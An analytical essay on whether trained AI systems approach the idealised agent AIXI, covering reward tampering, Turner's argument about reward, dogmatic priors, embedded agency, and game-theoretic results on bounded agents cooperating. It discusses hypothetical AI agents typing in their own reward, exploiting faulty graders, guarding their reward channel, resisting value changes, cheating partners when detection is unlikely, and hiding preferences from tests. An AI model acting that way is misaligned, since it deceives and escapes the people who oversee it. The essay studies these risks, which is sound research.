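The case that trained systems resemble AIXI is stronger for its predictor than for its planner. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If the data come from many sources, the predictor with the lowest expected penalty averages the sources' predictions using weights that follow Bayes' rule, as AIXI's predictor does.

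The weights may differ, however, because training of this kind pushes a network to weight each source by how often it occurs in the training data, while AIXI weights each program by its length. The two would agree only if the data or the training method favoured short programs in the right proportion. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a researcher named Lucius sketches an argument that fitting a large network by small local adjustments might approximate Solomonoff's method with little computation. He admits that much of the argument is not rigorous. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. Wyeth is optimistic about the resemblance, and wrote in the discussion of the announcement that language models are the best known approximation of AIXI.

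Suppose he is right. A good approximation of the predictor still might not produce an agent that acts like AIXI, because the planner decides which situations the predictor has to deal with. Suwandi measures the quality of a learned predictor by η, its expected extra penalty per episode compared with the ideal mixture, in bits, while some fixed policy collects the data. If another policy then uses the predictor, and returns lie between 0 and 1, the error in that policy's predicted return is at most

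$$\delta(c)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

Here *c* is any number we choose, and δ(*c*) is the probability that the new policy enters a situation that it reaches more than *c* times as often as the training policy did. If η = 0.001, the error for the training policy itself is at most about 0.02, because *c* can be 1 and δ is zero. If the new policy reaches some situations up to 100 times as often as the training policy did, the bound rises to about 0.19. A situation that never came up in training always counts towards δ, so if the policy is certain to enter one, the bound is useless. Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped.

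In the warehouse, nobody let the agent touch the keypad during training. A network could have learned to predict everything else perfectly and still predict anything about the result of typing in its own score. The tampering argument depends on AIXI's predictions about that untried action, which come from the universal prior. The network's predictions depend instead on how it generalises. It might wrongly predict a disaster and leave the keypad alone, or it might wrongly predict a large reward. Overestimates matter more because, as Suwandi points out, a planner tends to choose the actions whose value it overestimates. He adds that existing work doesn't establish the required accuracy for any deployed model.

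Language models also predict whole transcripts, including the agent's own actions, while AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found that predicting the actions too can stop even an ideal predictor from learning. They considered an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, a universal predictor of the whole transcript never settles on a high probability for this rule. Only an adversary that can solve problems no computer can solve could choose such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one itself. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one also solves the problem in deterministic environments. The problem may therefore never arise in practice, but a system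 that predicts transcripts well won't necessarily predict the effects of its actions well.

### Reward as a signal

The commenter's main objection concerns the planner. AIXI solves the problem of maximising reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to get some behaviour they want. Maximising reward produces that behaviour in simple cases, such as a program that plays a computer game and is too weak to cheat. In harder cases it may not, and a system that got high rewards while ignoring what the developer meant by them would be a failed product.

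On this view, the 2022 tampering argument is correct about the agents it describes, which solve a problem in which reward never had to convey anything, but it has little bearing on what companies will build. Developers have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes make a system's work easier to judge, and pretraining on human data may make it easier to predict how the system will generalise. The commenter expects developers to keep these features because they make the reward signal work, and to lengthen their systems' horizons only in ways that keep it working.

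The commenter proposes a better model, the assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same world and share one payoff, based on how well the outcome satisfies the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences, so the machine has to learn them from what the person says and does. If the warehouse agent were playing such a game, it would treat the supervisor's score as evidence about what she wants. It would gain nothing by typing in a 1 itself, because it can't learn her preferences from a number it made up.

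Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had also considered assistance games, and argued that the machine might come to treat the physical signals as what matters. The commenter objects that Cohen and his coauthors gave the machine unlimited ability to learn while keeping the person's side of the exchange as crude as possible, and that they ranked the machine's hypotheses by analogy with AIXI, which isn't a solution to an assistance game. People also know that everything they see and hear reaches them through physical channels, yet they still learn what others want.

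This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the problem can't be solved, but it doesn't show that present methods solve it. In an assistance game, the machine's payoff is the person's preferences by definition, whereas a developer has to produce that motive by training, using the very signals in question. Developers can reject a system that visibly ignores their signals, but they can't reject one that heeds them only because it hasn't yet found anything better to do. The commenter accepts that current methods are imperfect and that one could reasonably expect developers to move beyond them.

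### Does training make a system want reward?

Even if developers reward a system for the wrong thing, it won't necessarily pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. AIXI is a reward optimiser by definition, but Turner argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning generally won't be.

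In his argument, reward changes the network during training so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely to run in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Before each press, the robot's network was processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand that it could press the button itself, but its decisions come from tendencies concerned with rubbish, and pressing the button puts no rubbish away. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again and to care less about rubbish.

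Turner argues that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours robots that seek reward, the goal or red objects. He also points to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their aim. The proofs that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the most reward assume conditions such as trying every action often enough. Turner notes that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

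He limits the argument mainly to methods that adjust a policy directly, without an explicit model for planning ahead. He grants that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because the tasks have reward in common. He also grants that pretraining a language model first changes the starting point in ways he hadn't analysed. He concedes that AIXI maximises reward and would kill people to secure it, unless the reward were something like a constant. But as far as he knows, AIXI isn't the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

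One counter-argument is that researchers' search for better training methods might eventually find one that produces a reward optimiser, even if no present method does. Researchers invent many methods and keep the ones whose systems get more reward, on more kinds of task, with less data and computation. A commenter on Turner's essay accepts that learned policies probably aren't pure optimisers of anything, but points out that developers typically use training to find policies that get a lot of reward.

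Whether this pressure leads towards AIXI depends on how well developers detect cheating. Suppose honest work on a task earns 0.9 on average, while exploiting a flaw in the grading program earns 1 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does. Training then favours the exploit if the chance of detection is below 10%. If the chance is higher, training favours honest work, as the commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement would expect. If a task has no flaw to exploit, reward optimisers and honest workers score the same, so training favours neither.

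Turner's argument therefore weakens the practical claim considerably without refuting it, but it is less reassuring about safety than it may seem. A footnote in his essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. A robot that cares only about rubbish could come into conflict with its owners without resembling AIXI. Steven Byrnes argues that a superintelligence needs consequentialist search, meaning that it chooses actions by searching for those that best bring about a preferred future. His argument is also separate from any claim about reward.

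### Which AIXI?

Some objections to treating AIXI as the limit do not depend on one's view of reward. One concerns the choice of universal machine, which adds only a constant number of errors to a predictor's total. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI, because a bad choice of machine can permanently determine its behaviour.

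Their main construction works like this. Take any computable policy, such as "follow the warehouse rules". Define a punishing environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Then form a new prior

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\nu$ is the punishing environment, $\xi$ is the usual mixture and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. This still counts as a universal prior, since every computable environment keeps some weight.

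Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01, and suppose following the rules is worth 0.5 on a scale where the highest possible value is 1. While the agent follows the rules, the punishing environment and the usual mixture predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change, and the agent remains about 99% sure that breaking the rules would bring zero reward forever. Breaking them can then be worth at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01, so the agent follows the rules as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic.

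An AIXI with this prior would never touch the keypad, behaving as though the supervisor were almost certain to catch it and switch it off for good. But the construction also works for the policy "deliver short every week", and an AIXI with the resulting prior would cheat its partner every week. The bias needed is small by one measure, since a program for the original machine needs only seven extra bits to run on the new one when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

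This is a problem for the claim that agents converge towards "some version" of AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent's lifetime is finite, for any policy there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal one. Every policy is therefore some version of AIXI, and the claim is informative only if it also restricts the prior. Leike and Hutter consider the universal machines that define these bad priors unnatural, but they have no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller had earlier tried to find one by comparing how easily universal machines can imitate each other, but he didn't succeed.

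A contributor to the discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try many actions. An agent that expected permanent punishment would learn that it doesn't come, and after long enough all universal priors should agree. This would work against the simple dogmatic prior, but not against one that predicts punishment only for departures after the learning phase, which takes only slightly longer to describe. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent randomly picks a hypothesis, with more probable ones picked more often, and acts for a while as if it were true. But an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior may have to take great risks. Leike and Hutter warn that one such agent must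 take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

A trained system's network design and training data serve as its prior. Two companies' systems could both become extremely capable and still predict different consequences of breaking a rule that neither had ever broken. Nobody has shown that greater capability alone would remove such differences.

### An agent outside its world

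AIXI also doesn't account for the fact that any real system is an embedded agent, which means it is part of the world it reasons about and can be changed by it. AIXI's hypotheses describe what the environment will send in response to its actions, but none includes the possibility that the environment could change how AIXI chooses those actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but doesn't expect anything in the game to alter his brain.

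*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a game that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to illustrate the problem. An agent may take one of ten prizes from a box, or do a very long calculation that would let it take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot.

In a two-player version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate. If one of them is a machine that does the long calculation, it can exploit a cooperating partner and get 3 while the partner gets 0. But the partner can detect the heat from the calculation and defects if the machine warms up, leaving each with 1. A sensible machine would therefore skip the calculation and get 2. AIXI*tl*, the bounded version of AIXI, runs its full search in every cycle, so it heats up and gets 1. It also loses trades with partners that require a binding promise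 written into its program, because it has no action that rewrites its program.

Wyeth doesn't think the heat example is very good. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its hardware runs, it can learn from experience that some of them cause heat. If it doesn't control them, the game is unfair to it. He prefers the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its own actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep going back into the dangerous rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

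This failure makes AIXI a poor guide to interactions in which one party can inspect, copy or alter the other. It weakens the tampering argument less. AIXI can't represent a change to how it chooses, but it can learn that its rewards stop when somebody cuts a cable, which gives it a reason to guard the cable. Researchers have designed variants of AIXI that predict their own actions, and Wyeth tried to prove that one of them comes to act like AIXI when it can trust itself. He has since marked the proof as broken.

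### Which grows faster, the agent or its world?

Describing AIXI as the limit of growing computing power also ignores the computing power outside the agent. A real agent is smaller than the world that contains it, and that world includes people and other machines with computing power. Wyeth points out that the result of letting computing power grow without end may depend on how the agent's computing power grows relative to the rest of the world's.

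The trading agent described earlier does better to deliver in full as long as the chance of discovery is above 5%. Suppose it knows 1,000 ways to hide a short delivery and picks one at random, and its partner's inspectors can recognise 500 of them. The chance of discovery is 50%, so the agent delivers in full. If more computing power lets it find a million ways while the inspectors still recognise only 500, the chance falls to 0.05% and it cheats. But if the inspectors improve at the same rate and can recognise 500,000 of the million, the chance stays at 50% and the agent still delivers in full. Either pattern can continue as the agent's computing power grows without limit.

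AIXI corresponds most closely to the path on which only the agent improves, because it has unlimited computation but considers only environments that a program can generate. Conclusions about AIXI may therefore fit a single system that pulls far ahead of all others better than a world in which many systems improve together. Wyeth has also come to doubt that AIXI's theory can directly address agents with limited computation. Every real agent needs to ration its thinking and use aids such as a calculator or a notepad, which AIXI never needs to do.

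### What evidence would settle it?

Higher scores on ordinary tests don't settle the practical claim, since a reward maximiser and a system that has learned what people want would both score higher as they became more capable. Isolated cases of cheating don't settle it either. On Turner's account, a system rewarded in training for exploiting faulty graders could make a habit of it without having reward as its goal.

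Turner's definition of a reward optimiser suggests a more informative experiment. Researchers could train a series of increasingly capable systems by the same method and let each one choose between doing the task for no reward and getting the reward without doing the task. They would have to explain how to get the reward, so that ignorance couldn't account for good behaviour, and use kinds of reward and task that hadn't appeared together in training. If the share of systems choosing the reward rose steadily with capability, that would support the practical claim. If it stayed flat or fell, that would be weaker evidence against the claim, because a capable system might suspect a test and hide its preference.

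The commenter on the announcement also asks for a theoretical model of a sequence of agents, beginning with ones trained in short episodes. Each agent would play the assistance game better than the last, until one started to ignore the person's signals as AIXI would. The model would show how behaviour could improve for a long time and then suddenly fail, and which step in training caused the failure.

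The comparison with AIXI's predictor is easier to test, because researchers can generate data from a mixture of sources simple enough that they can calculate the ideal predictions. They could then check whether larger networks get closer to the ideal after actions that were rare in training as well as common ones. To test the prior's influence, they could compare systems with different designs and training data in situations new to all of them. If the systems' predictions converged as they became more capable, the choice of universal machine would matter less than Leike and Hutter's construction suggests.

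AIXI Labs limited its claim to agents that plan over long horizons and keep learning, so part of the evidence will come from what developers decide to build. The commenter expects developers to extend their systems' planning horizons only while their rewards still produce the behaviour they want. That expectation would be wrong if a company kept deploying long-horizon agents after its rewards had stopped producing that behaviour.

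## How can limits on memory and computation make selfish players cooperate?

The pessimists' case depends on trained systems coming to resemble AIXI, but it also assumes that a limit on computation can make a selfish agent cooperate. Game theorists have proved that this can happen when two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times. Their theorems quantify how tight the limit must be, so we can check how much growth in capability would end the cooperation.

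### How cooperation unravels

Suppose the two trading agents have a contract for exactly ten weeks. Each week they deliver at the same moment, and then each sees what the other sent. As before, each earns 3 if both deliver in full and 1 if both deliver short. If only one delivers short, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. If both deliver in full every week, each earns 30 in total. But if one agent delivers short in the tenth week only, while its partner always delivers in full, it earns 27 + 4 = 31, and there is no eleventh week in which its partner could retaliate.

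Both agents can work this out, so both will deliver short in week ten whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in week nine can then affect week ten, so both will deliver short in week nine too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier week, and it leaves each agent with 10 instead of 30.

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing only its own strategy. The game theorist Abraham Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of the finitely repeated game leads to defection in every round. Any supposed equilibrium with some cooperation would have a last week in which either agent might deliver in full. That agent could gain 1 by delivering short instead, and it would lose nothing later because its partner was going to deliver short in all the remaining weeks anyway.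 The argument holds whether the game lasts ten weeks or a million.

In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein attribute this result to the assumption that the players have unlimited computing power, which means they can and must carry the reasoning all the way back.

### Players as small machines

Game theorists often model a limited player as a finite automaton, a simple model of a computer. It has a fixed number of states and begins in one of them. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move then determines the next state. The automaton's only memory is its current state, so the number of states measures how complicated a strategy it can follow.

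Some well-known strategies need only two states. The grim strategy cooperates until the partner defects, then defects forever. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, then copies the partner's previous move.

Defecting only in week ten takes more states, at least ten. As long as the partner delivers in full, the machine receives the same input every week, so its next state depends only on its present one. A machine with nine states or fewer must repeat a state within ten weeks, and from then on it goes round the same loop. Its state in week ten is therefore one it was in during an earlier week, when it delivered in full, so it must deliver in full in week ten too. In general, a machine needs at least as many states as there are rounds to defect only in the last one.

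Now suppose that both machines have at most nine states and both play grim. Either machine's best alternative is to start delivering short in week nine, which earns 24 + 4 + 1 = 29. Full cooperation earns 30, so it is an equilibrium. Both machines serve purely selfish ends, and they cooperate only because neither has enough states to count to the last week. If one of them gained a tenth state, it could earn 31 by delivering short in that week.

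### Machines that can count and still cooperate

One might expect cooperation to fail as soon as the machines have more states than there are rounds. Neyman proved that it needn't in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any positive whole number *k*, there is a length $T_0$ with the following property. If the game lasts $T \ge T_0$ rounds, and the machines' sizes $m_1$ and $m_2$ satisfy

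$$T^{1/k}\;\le\;\min(m_1,m_2)\;\le\;\max(m_1,m_2)\;\le\;T^{k},$$

then there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff per round is within 1/*k* of the payoff for mutual cooperation. The players may pick their machines at random, which economists call a mixed strategy.

If *k* = 3 and the game lasts a million rounds, and if that is long enough for the theorem to apply, the machines can have anywhere from 100 to 10^18 states, and each player averages at least 2.67 out of 3. A machine with 10^18 states has a trillion times as many as it would need to count to the last round.

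The equilibrium works by occupying that memory. Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, outline a proof by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis. In this equilibrium, the players first make each other memorise something. They then cooperate for a while, prove to each other that they still remember it, and punish any deviation by defecting for ever.

A simplified example shows why this deters counting. Suppose each player opens by sending a random sequence of 20 moves, one of about a million possible sequences. Play then runs in loops of 100 rounds, with 80 rounds of cooperation and 20 in which the players repeat the opening sequences. To follow the loop, a machine needs about 100 states for each sequence it might have to remember, or roughly 100 million in all. Suppose the machine can have no more states than that, and that the game lasts 100,000 rounds.

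The machine needs about 100,000 states to count to the last round after one particular sequence, and it can free them only by giving up about 1,000 other sequences. If its partner sends one of those, the machine fails the recital and the partner defects for the rest of the game. The machine would therefore suffer a heavy loss about 1,000 times as often as it gained the extra point from defecting in the last round. So it cooperates in that round, even though it has 1,000 times as many states as there are rounds. The recitals include some defections, so the average payoff is slightly below 3.

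Mor and Rosenschein consider vulnerability to noise the main drawback of this approach. A pattern that works by using up the machine's capacity fails when there is noise. In the example, one garbled move during a recital would trigger permanent defection.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) also found how large the machines must be for cooperation to become impossible. According to Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, they showed that if both machines in a game of *n* rounds have at least 2^(*n*−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For ten rounds that is 512 states, one for each sequence of moves the partner could have made before the last round. On the other hand, for any small margin ε and a long enough game, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε, provided that at least one machine has fewer than

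$$2^{c\,n}\ \text{ states, where }\ c=\frac{\varepsilon}{12(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

If ε is 1/3, *c* is 1/48. A game of 4,800 rounds, if that is long enough, allows near-complete cooperation when one of the machines has fewer than 2^100 (about 10^30) states.

Even a small computer can have that many states, because a machine with *B* bits of memory can be in 2^*B* different states. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses this fact to bound how long such a machine can run before it repeats itself. Two agents that traded every day for ten years would need only about 3,650 bits each, less than half a kilobyte, to pass the point at which constant defection becomes the only equilibrium.

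Limiting program length has a similar effect. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* reports a 2005 result by Lacote that cooperation is possible in a finitely repeated game if and only if, for one of the players, the length of the shortest program for their strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds. Modern language models take up billions of bits, and few interactions last for billions of rounds, so if these models cooperate in interactions of known length, it is unlikely to be because they lack the memory to count rounds. They may still have failed to think of defecting at the end, but these theorems don't address that possibility because they concern only what a machine can carry out.

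### When memory has a price

A limit on memory can also destroy cooperation. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies a game that never ends, in which the players may use machines of any finite size. Each player cares first about average payoff, but prefers the smaller of two machines that earn the same average.

Suppose both players use the grim machine. Neither ever defects, so neither machine enters its punishment state, and a player can drop that state without losing anything. The remaining one-state machine always cooperates, so the partner can defect every round and earn 4 each time. Rubinstein proved that full cooperation can't be the outcome of this game. With the payoffs used here, the players either average 1 each or take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. If they share the turns equally, they average 2. This arrangement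 survives because the state in which a machine takes its turn to defect is also its punishment state, and the machine stays there until the partner cooperates.

*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) changes two assumptions and reaches the opposite conclusion. Each state in a player's machine slightly lowers that player's payoff, and the players can pick their machines at random. As the deduction per state shrinks towards zero, the players can get arbitrarily close to full cooperation. In this equilibrium they begin by punishing each other, so that nobody can gain by removing the punishment states from their machine.

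Tighter limits don't always make selfish players more cooperative. A fixed limit on memory can prevent a player from exploiting the last round, but even a tiny penalty for using memory can remove the threats that kept both sides cooperating.

### Doubt, contentment and slow thinking

Ignorance about the other player, like a small memory, can make selfish players cooperate. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps and colleagues showed how incomplete information about a player's options, motives or behaviour can explain cooperation in a game of known length.

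Suppose an agent with a ten-week contract thinks that its partner is either a simple program that plays grim or an agent that delivers short every week. If the first agent always delivers short, it earns 13 against the grim program and 10 against the other. Alternatively, it can deliver in full for as long as its partner does, and deliver short in week ten. That earns 31 against the grim program and 9 against the other. If $p$ is the probability of the grim program, starting honestly is better when

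$$31p+9(1-p)>13p+10(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ is above 1/19, or about 5%.

A selfish partner now has a reason to imitate the grim program. If it delivers in full for eight weeks and short from week nine, it earns 29 from an agent that reasons this way, compared with 13 if it delivers short from the first week. Two selfish agents may therefore both deliver in full for most of the contract. Their cooperation becomes more fragile as the end approaches. With *r* weeks left, the required probability is 1/(2*r* − 1), which reaches a third when two weeks remain. In the last week, no probability is high enough to justify delivering in full.

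This is a limit on data, and more computation won't necessarily remove it. As long as a selfish partner imitates the program perfectly, nothing in its record distinguishes it from the program. An agent that could inspect its partner's code would know which one it faced, and would lose this reason to cooperate if the partner was selfish.

The economist Roy Radner assumed that each player will settle for a strategy that is almost the best reply to the other's. As Rubinstein summarises the result, players can then come close to full cooperation in a finite game. In the ten-week contract, grim earns 30 against grim, while the best reply earns 31. An agent that doesn't mind missing out on 0.1 a week has no reason to switch. The last-round gain is 1 however long the contract runs, so over 1,000 weeks the agent would need to overlook only 0.001 a week.

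Greater capability will end this kind of cooperation if the agent ignores the extra point because finding it takes too much computation. Once the agent can find the point easily, it will take it. Faster hardware won't change the behavior of an agent designed to stop at a good enough result.

Mor and Rosenschein show that a limit on speed can make selfish players cooperate. Their players have a fixed amount of time instead of a fixed number of rounds, and each comparison takes one tick. A grim player makes one comparison per round, to check its partner's last move. A player that wants to defect at the end must also compare a counter with the length of the game. It makes no move during that comparison, and its grim partner treats the pause as a defection. The result assumes that a player can't compare numbers as large as the game's length in a single tick. In a game of a million ticks, those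 numbers are about 20 bits long. A faster player could check the clock without pausing, so in this case more computing power would remove the obstacle to defection.

### Games with no known last round

Players with unlimited computing power can also cooperate, even if they can't read each other's source code and don't reason alike, as long as they don't know which round will be the last. Suppose that after each week the contract has a chance δ of continuing for another. Economists call δ the discount factor because it can also represent the weight a player gives next week's payoff compared with this week's.

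Let both agents play grim. An agent that keeps delivering in full can expect a total of

$$3+3\delta+3\delta^2+\cdots=\frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

If it delivers short now, it gets 4 this week and then 1 in every week that follows:

$$4+\delta+\delta^2+\cdots=4+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that delivering in full is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, or

$$\delta\ge\tfrac13.$$

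If δ is 0.9, honesty earns 30 and cheating earns 13. If δ is 0.2, honesty earns 3.75 and cheating earns 4.25. The condition for cooperation doesn't depend on the agents' memory or speed. Being able to count rounds doesn't help them when there is no last round to count to, so an agent with perfect foresight has the same reason to cooperate as one with very little.

The condition requires that the contract could always continue. If both agents know that it can't run past week 1,000, perhaps because one of the firms will close, backward induction starts from that week and works back to the first, even if the contract will almost certainly end sooner.

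### Would players find the cooperative equilibrium?

These results show that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. Constant defection is also an equilibrium in every version of the game described here that has a fixed number of rounds or a chance of continuing, because a player whose opponent always defects can do no better than always defect too. Aaronson points out that games usually have several equilibria and that no general principle predicts which one will prevail. Hernández and Solan ask only whether two machines are best replies to each other, not how the players came to have them.

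The search isn't easy, because a player in a game of *n* rounds has 2^(2^*n* − 1) strategies by Halpern's count, or about 10^308 for ten rounds. In Neyman's equilibrium, the players must also settle on the same elaborate routine of memorising and reciting before they start.

Simulations of evolving players have given mixed results. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, a population of automata that initially mostly defected came to cooperate in a finitely repeated game. Cooperation broke down when the researchers penalised machines for their size, broadly as Rubinstein's result suggests. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that other players eventually exploit cooperation and drive it out, though partial cooperation can flourish for a long time first. Someone who watched such a population only briefly could mistake a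 temporary phase for a stable one. Nachbar attributes the success of cooperation in Robert Axelrod's computer simulation to restrictions on the available strategies.

### When only one player can count

Cooperation can last for most of the ten-week contract even when only one player is limited. Suppose one agent has unlimited memory, and its partner is a machine with at most eight states that plays grim. The unlimited agent delivers in full for nine weeks and short in the tenth, so it earns 31 and its partner earns 27. If the partner delivers short before the tenth week, the unlimited agent delivers short from then on.

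Neither agent can do better. No strategy earns more than 31 against grim. The partner could deliver short first, but with eight states it can't wait beyond week eight, for the same reason that a nine-state machine can't wait until week ten. Delivering short in week eight would earn it 21 + 4 + 2 = 27, which is no improvement. So the two agents cooperate fully in nine weeks out of ten, even though one of them can count the weeks. If the partner had nine states, it could wait until week nine and earn 29, and this arrangement would fail. The partner's limit sustains the cooperation, and the larger agent goes along because defecting early would bring punishment.

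Neyman's survey gives a general version. If the smaller machine grows with the length of the game, but more slowly than exponentially, a long enough prisoner's dilemma has equilibria close to full cooperation, however large the other machine is. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, another of his papers, also requires such a bound on only one of the two machines.

However, the general result doesn't guarantee a fair division. It covers every possible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least 1. Both players average about 3 in one of these equilibria, but in another the larger machine averages about 3.67 and the smaller one about 1, which is no more than it would get by always defecting. The smaller machine can also be the one that gets the larger share, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one division over another.

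The weaker player's guaranteed minimum depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a one-state machine can secure a payoff of 1 per round by always defecting, whether or not its opponent predicts this. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so a player is safe only as long as its opponent can't predict its choices.

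Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that in games of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, a larger machine gains no lasting advantage unless it is exponentially larger. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that when each player has two moves, the threshold against a machine with *k* states is near 2^*k* states. An opponent would therefore need about 10^15 states to gain a lasting advantage over a 50-state machine. Beyond the threshold, the larger machine does almost as well as if it knew every move in advance, so in matching pennies the smaller one loses nearly every round.

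An agent that has more memory than its partners but no other advantage can therefore still have a selfish reason to cooperate with them, except near the end of their dealings or where the extra memory lets it predict them in a direct conflict. But all these theorems assume that the moves and payoffs are fixed, and that the weaker player sees every defection and can always retaliate in a way that hurts. In the ten-week contract, the larger agent delivers in full for nine weeks only because its partner can still lower its payoff by 2 a week by delivering short. If the larger agent found another supplier or learned to hide a short delivery, it could start cheating in the first week.

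## Would ideal agents cooperate with each other?

If the two trading agents met only once, neither could punish the other afterwards. A selfish agent with unlimited computation would also lack the limits that can keep a smaller one honest. The earlier argument that AIXI defects in a single round assumed that the other player's move is independent of AIXI's own. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger but doubtful for another AIXI, which reasons in exactly the same way. Researchers had to find agents that can reliably learn to predict each other before they could work out what two ideal agents would do.

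### Why one AIXI can't count on predicting another

AIXI learns about another player by Bayes' rule, as it learns about anything else. Bayesian learning is sure to work if the agent gives a positive prior probability to the true environment, including the other agents in it. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if the players in an infinitely repeated game meet this condition, know the rules and plan optimally, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium described earlier.

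Two AIXIs don't meet the condition of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Each considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can compute AIXI's actions, so neither considers a world that contains another AIXI. Their predictions might still be accurate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help for long. If we give the first agent a correct hypothesis about the second, the first agent's beliefs change, and perhaps its behaviour, so the second agent needs a new hypothesis about the first. That new hypothesis may change the second agent's behaviour, which would make the original hypothesis out of date. The theorem requires a set of strategies that includes the best strategies for agents whose beliefs range over that same set. Finding a large set like this is known as the grain of truth problem.

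*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. An agent that knows the other player is using one of these strategies, but not which one, does best to cooperate until it thinks the other is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good. That strategy is also in the set, so two such agents can learn to predict each other, and they end up both cooperating forever or both defecting forever. If tit-for-tat is added, the set no longer contains the best strategy.

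### An oracle that answers questions about itself

To get a much larger set, Leike and his coauthors used a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. Given a program *T* and a number *p*, this one must answer yes if the probability that *T* outputs 1 is greater than *p*, and no if it is smaller. *T* may itself consult the oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions that depend on its own answers.

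The oracle can avoid the paradox this seems to invite by answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. But the rules don't fix the answer when the probability is exactly *p*, which is one half here, and they allow random answers. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer breaks the rules.

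With such an oracle, one can build a version of AIXI that understands others of its kind. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. The weighted average of these hypotheses, which the agent uses for its predictions, is itself an environment of this type. The agent can then choose between two actions by asking one question. If their values are $V_1$ and $V_2$, on a scale from 0 to 1, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

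$$\frac{V_1-V_2+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is more than one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, the oracle says yes, and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

So this agent is also a program with access to the oracle. Every other agent built the same way therefore has a world containing this agent among its hypotheses, so they all have a grain of truth about each other.

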